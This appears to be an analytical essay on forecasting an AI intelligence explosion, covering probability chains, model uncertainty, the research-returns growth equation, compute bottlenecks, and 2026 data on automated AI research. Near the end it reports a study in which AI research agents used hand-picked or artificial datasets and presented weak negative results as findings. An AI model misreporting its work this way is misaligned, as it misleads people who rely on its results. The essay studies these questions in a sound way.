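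Anyone can use this check on a chain of estimates by multiplying a few neighboring steps and asking whether the result is believable. Nielsen's own lowest figures for the last two steps imply only a 2% chance that human-level machines, if built, would transform the world. A skeptic who finds that too low should raise one of the figures, which will also raise the 0.2%.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

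The philosopher David Chalmers broke up the claim into premises instead of probabilities, so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that:

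1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that AI++ will exist before too long. Each statement carries the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

Chalmers gave two arguments for expecting AI. First, the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. An opponent could answer that the brain is not purely mechanical, or that evolution needed enormous luck. Chalmers considered these replies possible but not very plausible. Neither argument implies a date. He put the probability of human-level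 AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so an AI built that way would soon have a better successor. But making a simulated brain more accurate does not make it smarter than the original. Chalmers expected that simulated brains would still help researchers find a method they could improve.

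The step to AI++ is Good's argument with its missing premise filled in, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence will never rise more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow.

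Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replied mainly that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on other people's work and comparing two people doesn't show whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that the growth assumptions behind such arguments are scientifically implausible. Researchers have since tried to measure the returns to research effort.

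The thesis also assumes that intelligence is measurable. Chalmers admitted that if the argument works on one scale, it will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, where repeated doublings appear as equal steps. He therefore restated the argument for a specific ability, such as programming. Better programmers would write programs that were even better at programming. This explosion would matter if programming ability correlated with abilities people care about, such as doing science, but whether it does is a separate question.

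For Chalmers, a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. A war could destroy the laboratories, energy could run short, governments could ban the work, or the machines could decide that building their successors was not in their interest. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and, in an account published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, took "absent defeaters" to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". That reading would make the conclusion trivial. The paper rules it out, because diminishing returns could also get in the way, but they would make a premise false and so don't count as a defeater. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to continue or choose to stop others.

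His conclusion therefore needs an estimate of the chance of defeaters before it becomes a forecast. Someone who gives each premise 90%, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 73% for superintelligence absent defeaters. If she also thinks there is an even chance that no defeater occurs, her forecast is about 36%. That is her probability of superintelligence, not of an intelligence explosion, which would compress years of progress into months. Chalmers's premise would hold even if machines took thirty years to get from AI+ to AI++.

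### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should not multiply probabilities along a chain like this at all. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the standard example of what can go wrong. (Arbital was an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed.) In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but Trump's chance on prediction markets was 75%.

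Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was too low in August, since unlikely things happen. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, because Silver should have judged the last stages on the assumption that Trump had already passed the first four. A candidate who had done that would probably be stronger than he looked in August.

Suppose a candidate must pass six stages and is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. His chance of passing any one stage, considered alone, is 50%, and multiplying the six chances as if the stages were independent gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because half of candidates are strong and a strong candidate passes all six stages 53% of the time. Once he has passed four stages, he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of passing the last two is 81%.

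Dependence between steps can lower the combined probability as well as raise it. If researchers reach human-level AI only after a century of work and at enormous cost, that suggests improvements are hard to find, which makes rapid self-improvement less likely. A forecaster has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and ask what she would have learned from them. Arbital points out that people who know this still adjust too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing it.

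Another mistake is to treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. Nielsen's chain has the same weakness. One commenter pointed out that human-level software could transform the world without becoming more intelligent, because people could copy it as easily as any program and run it faster. Chalmers mentions brain implants and other enhancements as a route to greater-than-human intelligence that doesn't require human-level AI first.

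Finally, people prefer middling probabilities, and a skeptic is tempted to list more stages. This is the objection Nielsen's reader raised. A long list of stages may be especially persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. Yudkowsky called the whole approach a "doomed methodology" and recommended against it.

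That goes too far, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and a careful forecaster can look for every mistake on Arbital's list. People also make the opposite mistake of overestimating the chance that every step will succeed, and refusing to multiply gives them no protection against it. *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), a post on Tim van Gelder's blog, connects the fallacy with an older finding that people fail to multiply along a chain of independent events. Ten independent steps that each have a 90% chance will all succeed only 35% of the time, which is much less than most people would guess.

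### Adding up too many routes

A believer can exaggerate the probability of an outcome by listing routes to it, just as a skeptic can understate it by listing steps. The post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes this. If only one of several routes can happen, their probabilities add up, and so do the errors in them. If there were ten such routes to an intelligence explosion, each with a true probability of 2%, the total would be 20%, but someone who rated each route at 5%, which sounds just as modest, would get 50%. According to the post, people rarely do this sum explicitly. More often they say that the case for something "is disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit.

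The chances of different routes also can't simply be added, because more than one may succeed. If five independent routes each have a 30% chance, the chance that at least one works is 83%. If all five depend on the same condition, such as improvements to AI not becoming harder to find too quickly, the total may be no higher than 30%. The routes to a singularity that people proposed to Hanson in 1998 probably shared conditions of this kind, so having many of them raised the overall chance less than it seemed to.

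### How the description changes the estimate

One of Nielsen's commenters suggested avoiding these problems by asking people for the probability of the whole event. He argued that people's probabilities for the separate steps rarely multiply to their probability for the whole, and that if their errors are all in the same direction, each extra step makes the result worse. But people's direct answers depend on how the question describes the event.

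Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. They predicted that an event would seem more probable if its description were "unpacked" into specific ways it could happen. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the idea on doctors and medical students.

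In one experiment, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, written out. The total probability of everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy should have been the same in both groups, but it was 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one. The average estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

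In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year, living one to ten years, or living longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether he would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. So people underrate possibilities that nobody has mentioned, rather than simply exaggerating whatever they are asked about.

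The effect extended to decisions. Students who read a long list of possible causes for a patient's headache recommended a brain scan 32% of the time, compared with 20% for those whose list named only sinusitis.

Later experiments found that unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples had no effect and listing atypical ones lowered estimates. The researchers thought people read the descriptions too narrowly. For example, someone who hears "death from asthma, flu or another natural cause" may think mainly of asthma and flu and forget about heart disease. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that extra detail often made an event seem less likely, because it made the event harder to think about and people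 took that difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely.

Forecasters therefore can't correct an estimate by subtracting a standard amount for unpacking. The medical results are still a reason to be careful with questions such as "How likely is an intelligence explosion?" That question leaves the alternatives as vague as "none of the above" did for the Stanford doctors. The alternatives include diminishing returns, shortages of computing power, regulation and war. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend describing the possibilities in similar detail before comparing them. A forecaster can also make both a direct estimate and a step-by-step one. If she gets 20% from one and 2% from the other, at least one is wrong, and looking for the step responsible will teach her more than averaging the two.

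### When the argument itself may be wrong

All of these estimates assume that the forecaster has set up the problem correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens when she might not have. The chance that the argument or model behind a probability is itself wrong is known as model uncertainty. Let X be the event, and let A now mean that the argument about it is sound. Then

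P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated only P(X|A). Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, and adding the original one in a billion hardly changes it. The answer is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and it comes almost entirely from the chance that the report is wrong.

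One in a thousand is not too high an estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedicine, which implies that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, staff get drug doses wrong 1–2% of the time, though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

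An argument can be flawed in its calculation, its model or its underlying theory. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity supplies additional heat. Kelvin's error is the most worrying kind for anyone who splits a claim into steps, because he could not have listed a process that no one had discovered.

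Ord and colleagues focused mainly on particle colliders. One safety analysis put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven would turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would make it 0.3% likely to contain a mistake. It did contain a mistake, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not already destroyed the Earth, and people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however high the risk. Two researchers published this objection after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.

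Other physicists have quoted far smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If there is a one in a million chance that his argument is unsound, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it is, the total chance of disaster is about 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times his figure. That is still very small, but almost all of it comes from the possibility that his argument is unsound.

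### Proofs of impossibility and claims of certainty

The formula applies to any claimed proof that an intelligence explosion can't happen. One of Nielsen's commenters compared self-improving machines to perpetual motion. He wrote that if a computer could build a slightly more intelligent computer, the process would never end and would lead to infinite intelligence, so he rejected the step from human-level AI to self-improvement. His argument shows at most that improvement must stop somewhere. It could stop just above human level, as it does when each gain is half the last, or far above it.

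But suppose someone has a better proof and is 99% sure it is sound. If she would otherwise give an explosion a 20% chance, her credence should be 1% × 20%, or 0.2%. If the chance of a serious flaw in her proof is 1 in 1,000, the better estimate for published papers, her credence should be 1 in 5,000. To go below one in a million, she would need to be wrong less than once in 200,000 such arguments, and nobody has that record with arguments about future technology.

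The same reasoning lowers the confidence of believers. Someone who is 70% sure that Good's argument is sound, and who would give an explosion a 10% chance if it isn't, should put the overall chance of an explosion at 73%, even though the argument, if sound, makes one certain.

Model uncertainty matters much less for moderate estimates. If a forecaster's model gives 20%, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is unsound and would estimate 5% in that case, her overall estimate is 18.5%. The correction is important when someone multiplies a probability near 0 or 100% by enormous stakes.

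This reasoning doesn't make every absurd danger worth worrying about, even though no argument is perfectly reliable. Ord and colleagues considered the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows of any mechanism by which it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. An intelligence explosion has a proposed mechanism, so P(X|not A) is not negligible when A is a proof that it can't happen. But the formula doesn't supply that probability, and people who disagree about it will get different answers.

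Ord and colleagues applied the method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take a report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The combined probability is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

A second argument can reduce the chance of error if it fails for different reasons. If two impossibility proofs are independent and each is 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. The collider physicists similarly argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't evaporate probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Arguments about an intelligence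 explosion are rarely this independent, because most of them, on both sides, depend on how quickly improvements to AI become harder to find.

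## The feedback model and what has been measured

Economists use a standard equation to model whether a growing research workforce can keep up with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues apply it to a world in which AI systems do all AI research. For simplicity, their version leaves out limits on computing power and data.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labor, whether people or machines supply it. The equation is

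dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportion by which software improves per unit of time:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the growth rate. A lower λ means that some of the new researchers duplicate work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same workforce improves software half as fast once the software is twice as good.

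While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. After full automation, the workforce is itself software. If a better program needs half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so E is proportional to A. Writing E = kA gives

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

Each doubling of software quality now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce doubles, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Growth accelerates when r is above 1, continues at the same rate when r is 1, and slows down when r is below 1.

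The step from A to E is exact only if A measures how efficiently a system runs. If A measures how efficiently a developer can train a system, an increase in A produces a more capable system instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective workforce grows in proportion to capability, which they call "potentially questionable".

Their central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 and divides it by 2.01. The rate ends up 1.31 times as high, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, and the next two doublings take about 3.4 and 2.6 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at the starting pace takes about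 five weeks. If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings take more than six years.

r does not determine how much progress speeds up when research is first automated. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that is enough for 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ. If r were below 1, such a workforce might still speed up progress greatly at first, but the pace would then decline.

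The equation doesn't reliably predict the size of that jump. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in the workforce raises the growth rate almost 16,000-fold, so software quality would double in about twelve minutes, which is less time than any training run takes. Economists have checked such models mostly against growth of a few percent a year, and Chan and colleagues warn that the models may fail for very large amounts of labor.

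### Estimates of r

We can estimate r from historical data. When software improves at a steady rate, E^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so r equals the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort.

This helps us assess the first of Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis, that good ideas get harder to find. The best-known evidence for it is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times in the same period, so r was about 5, far above 1, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Bloom and colleagues counted spending, which includes equipment, so r for labor alone would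 be lower. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this would stop the feedback loop only if difficulty grew faster than the automated workforce did.

For AI software, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. But the 90% intervals are very wide, running from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models and from 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7 for the other two subfields. Only the interval for language models excludes 1.

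To show what such an interval implies, Li and colleagues fitted a normal (bell-shaped) curve for the logarithm of r to the first interval. The curve gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the model's median time from full automation to infinite growth is about 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years, because r may be only slightly above 1. These figures illustrate the spread that one interval allows and are not evidence that the interval is right.

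Ho and Whitfill themselves think the data are poor. They used publications in each subfield as a stand-in for research labor, but ideas move between subfields. For example, modern language models depend on residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a neural network), which researchers developed for computer vision. A count of language papers omits that work. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they had to assume that it grew at a constant rate.

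It is also unclear how much of the measured progress came from research labor. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of it may have come from better data, and many of the efficiency gains may come from a few innovations that help mainly in very large training runs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is one of these. An estimate that attributes such gains to researchers is too high for a period when the supply of chips hardly grows. Epoch AI also points out that some earlier analyses erred in the other direction by underestimating how fast software had improved.

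The separate values of λ and β are less reliable than their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. But the model usually includes λ because researchers duplicate one another's work, which would keep it at or below 1. The separate values matter because the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the pace would take about 32 months to rise tenfold instead of 17.

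### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's second objection is that progress in a complex field is limited by its slowest necessary part. In AI research, the main candidate for that part is computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and making more copies of an AI researcher doesn't provide more chips.

Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this by measuring research input at OpenAI directly. By their estimates, its computing budget grew about 3.7-fold a year from late 2022 to 2025, and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power a two-thirds weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency improved about threefold a year. These figures put r just below 1, even with both inputs growing.

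In a software-driven explosion, only labor would grow. If labor has a third of the weight, r must be divided by three, which puts all of their estimates below 1, including those from publications. That calculation assumes that labor can replace computing power with an elasticity of substitution, the quantity Nordhaus's model also depended on, of exactly 1. If the elasticity is higher, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully, but if it is lower, the shortage eventually stops them.

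Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that labor and computing power are substitutes if small experiments stay informative as the leading systems grow, but strong complements if experiments have to grow along with those systems. Chan and colleagues accept that a software-driven explosion would not be possible in the second case. Nobody knows which case is right. Researchers can already predict some properties of large systems from very small ones, but many improvements that work in small systems fail in large ones.

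Complements don't have to stop the acceleration immediately. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the economists' case with an elasticity of about 0.83. If companies put an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers to work on today's chips, software progress would become at most about 30 times as fast. At that pace a year's progress takes less than two weeks, so this limit is compatible with an intelligence explosion. But progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find, unless the supply of chips grew too.

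There is less evidence about the other bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. AI systems can make up for this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check their attempts, but less easily in biology, where someone has to run the experiment. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which ones. Training runs can take three months or more, and extra researchers don't shorten a run that has already started.

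### Physical limits

Thorstad's third objection is that physical limits stop any process of growth. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, so the dispute is about how much improvement is possible before then. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after full automation. In Chan and colleagues' model, progress becomes ten times as fast after an improvement of less than 400-fold. Even the low end of Forethought's range is far above that, although the range is a modeling assumption and not a measurement. Transistors in the 1970s were also far from their physical limits, and people could not tell from those limits how fast chips would improve before reaching them.

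In *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues cite Thorstad when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind in von Foerster's population curve, "a strong assumption". They expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity, but write that nobody knows where those frictions will begin. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to expect the curve to bend, but they don't show where it will.

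### Explosive growth without a singularity

If r stays above 1, Chan and colleagues' equation leads to a mathematical singularity. With their central values and a first doubling of 4.5 months, A becomes infinite after about 19 months. They treat this as a sign that the model has broken down by then. This doesn't settle whether runaway growth has to head toward infinity.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that it doesn't. The standard equation makes dA/dt proportional to a power of A, but Ord allows dA/dt to be any function of A.

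| dA/dt is proportional to | How A grows | Infinite on a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | With the square of time | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A × log A | As an exponential of an exponential | No |
| A² | Hyperbolically | Yes |

Growth in the third row is faster than any exponential, yet A is finite on every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of its number of colleagues. To find out whether a function takes A to infinity by a finite date, Ord adds up the time that each small gain takes. If the total stays below a fixed limit however high A climbs, there is a singularity.

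When progress is continuous, few functions grow faster than an exponential without reaching a singularity. But AI research proceeds in steps, because a new system can't help with research until someone has trained and deployed it. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. If the generation time can't shrink below some positive minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite on any date, even if each generation improves on the last by a larger factor than the one before.

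A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink toward zero fast enough that their sum stays finite. The doubling argument that Hutter quotes meets this condition, because each generation takes half as long as the one before. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Designing better chip-making machines takes decades, and training a large model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but he expects the gains from that alone to run out soon.

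He considers it more plausible that progress would go through four stages. It would start out exponential, at the speed of human research, then become faster than exponential as machines take over and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, it would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and finally level off. An intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense could happen during the second or third stage.

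So Ord's result is a reason to doubt that growth would become infinite, but it gives little reason to doubt the danger. Li and colleagues also find that any fixed delay removes the singularity from their model. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' central values, however, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every six months. At that rate, software would go from a thousand times better than at the start to a million times better in about six months. Ord adds that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

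His analysis also limits what measurements of r can establish. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole path of A, and strong returns in one stretch can offset weak returns in another. An r above 1 over the range researchers have observed is evidence for an explosion, but it doesn't show what r will be when software is a thousand times better. Rising growth rates don't guarantee a singularity either. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential forever without producing one.

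### What counts as exponential

All of these categories depend on the scale for A, just as Chalmers's argument depended on the scale for intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess, where a lead of 400 points on the Elo rating scale means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of 1.8 every year. Both descriptions fit the same games, so calling AI progress exponential or linear means little without naming the scale.

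A singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. But the singularity can disappear on a scale that has a maximum. For example, if a system makes mistakes less and less often, the average time between mistakes can go to infinity while the share of correct answers only rises to 100%.

Ord warns that this applies to one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. Chan and colleagues note that it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 systems will complete tasks that take a person several months. But even a system with an infinite time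 horizon, which would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's test, could be poor at research that needs original ideas. The faster doubling is therefore good evidence that systems are becoming more useful, but weak evidence about the returns to research effort.

### How soon an observer could tell

If an explosion began, people would want to know while there was still time to respond. Li and colleagues calculated how long detection would take under ideal conditions. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each multiplies software quality by the same factor. If r is 1, improvements arrive at a constant average rate. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next arrive sooner on average.

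The observer in their calculation has great advantages. She knows exactly when each improvement arrives, what the initial rate is, and how strong any acceleration would be. She waits for a preset number of improvements, then decides once whether growth is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table uses Chan and colleagues' central values, and "time left" means the average time until the model's singularity.

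| Each improvement raises quality by | Improvements she must see | Average time that takes | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Small improvements give more warning because there are more of them to count. Let ℓ be the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. When ℓ is small, she must see about 3.19/ℓ^(2/3) improvements to detect the acceleration, so an acceleration that is eight times weaker per improvement takes four times as many improvements to detect. The first few gaps between improvements provide almost no evidence because the two hypotheses predict nearly the same gaps. Most of the information comes from later gaps. If each improvement doubles the arrival rate,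 she can be confident only after progress has become more than ten times as fast.

As Li and colleagues note, the table illustrates their model and is not a forecast. They also point out that the size of an improvement has no clear counterpart in real research. The model leaves out computing power and data. Its main lesson is that the warning time depends on whether AI progress comes mostly from many small steps or from a few large ones, which nobody has measured.

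Real observers also lack this observer's advantages. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that she would need about 1.6 times as many improvements if she didn't know the initial rate. Even counting improvements is difficult. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, and a day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. Someone tracking the pace of discovery would have had to decide whether to count 722 new ideas, 719, or 372, the number of families of related results into which OpenAI had grouped them. But people inside an AI company have information that the feedback model omits, because they could look directly at what their systems were doing instead of inferring it from the timing of results.

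### The measurements of 2026

One can weigh each finding from 2026 by how much more likely it is if r exceeds 1 than if r doesn't. Here r means the returns with a roughly fixed supply of chips, since a software loop has to work within that limit. Nobody has measured these likelihood ratios, but rough values are enough to separate strong evidence from weak.

The most striking figures concern automation. Chan and colleagues cite two from Anthropic. In March 2026 AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development on their own, with people giving only general oversight, and by August they did 26%. The share of its approved code that AI systems wrote had gone from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. OpenAI, according to Li and colleagues, measured 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday in mid-August. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over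 many steps by itself.)

These numbers have weaknesses, since Anthropic used its own models to rate the work and a day of an agent's running time is not a day of useful research. Even if the numbers are accurate, the likelihood ratio between r = 0.7 and r = 1.5 is close to 1. Companies had vast amounts of code to train AI systems on, automatic tests to check the results and rapidly growing budgets, so the systems would have learned to write most of the code at either value of r, though perhaps a little sooner at 1.5.

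The figures are much better evidence that machines can take over AI research, which the argument also requires. Suppose someone gives full automation by 2035 a 50% chance and gives r a 40% chance of exceeding 1. If she thinks an explosion needs both and nothing else, her credence in one is 20%. If the figures then triple her odds on automation, raising its probability to 75%, her credence in an explosion rises to 30%. More figures of the same kind cannot raise it above 40%, because they don't change her estimate of r.

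Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady", so all this automation has not produced an obvious surge. That isn't much evidence against r either, because partial automation can't speed up research very much. If AI systems did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace, and 95% to make research twenty times as fast. If progress was still steady at 95%, something else, probably computing power, would have to be limiting it, and that would be strong evidence against a software explosion.

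In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues asked a question closer to r. They looked for the point of self-sustaining acceleration, at which AI systems can accelerate AI progress without any growth in human labor or computing power. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires reaching at least that point. According to Chan and colleagues, the productivity gains measured so far fall short of it, but the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

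That evidence bears on both premises, since the threshold depends on the strength of the loop as well as on how much of the work AI systems do. AI development would probably fall short of the threshold today whether or not r exceeds 1, because people still do much of the research. It is somewhat more likely to be approaching the threshold if r is high, since no amount of automation would reach it if r were low enough. A likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 seems reasonable. It can't be much higher while the calculation depends on how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, because they mostly don't publish those figures.

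*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that automation is incomplete. It tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had to produce a paper good enough for such a conference, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

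The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions much like those in the original papers, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. When they asked other AI tools for reviews, the tools pointed out many of the same problems, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.

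Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the failures were obvious, and a second run on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all of them. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some on more papers. Chan and colleagues report that the even newer GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

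This result is almost no evidence about r, because we would be about as likely to see agents with poor research judgment whether ideas get harder to find slowly or quickly. It is evidence that full automation is not close, and that research judgment may hold up the other tasks. If agents can do all the engineering but people must still choose the questions and recognize dead ends, the human share of the work limits the speed-up, as in the calculation above.

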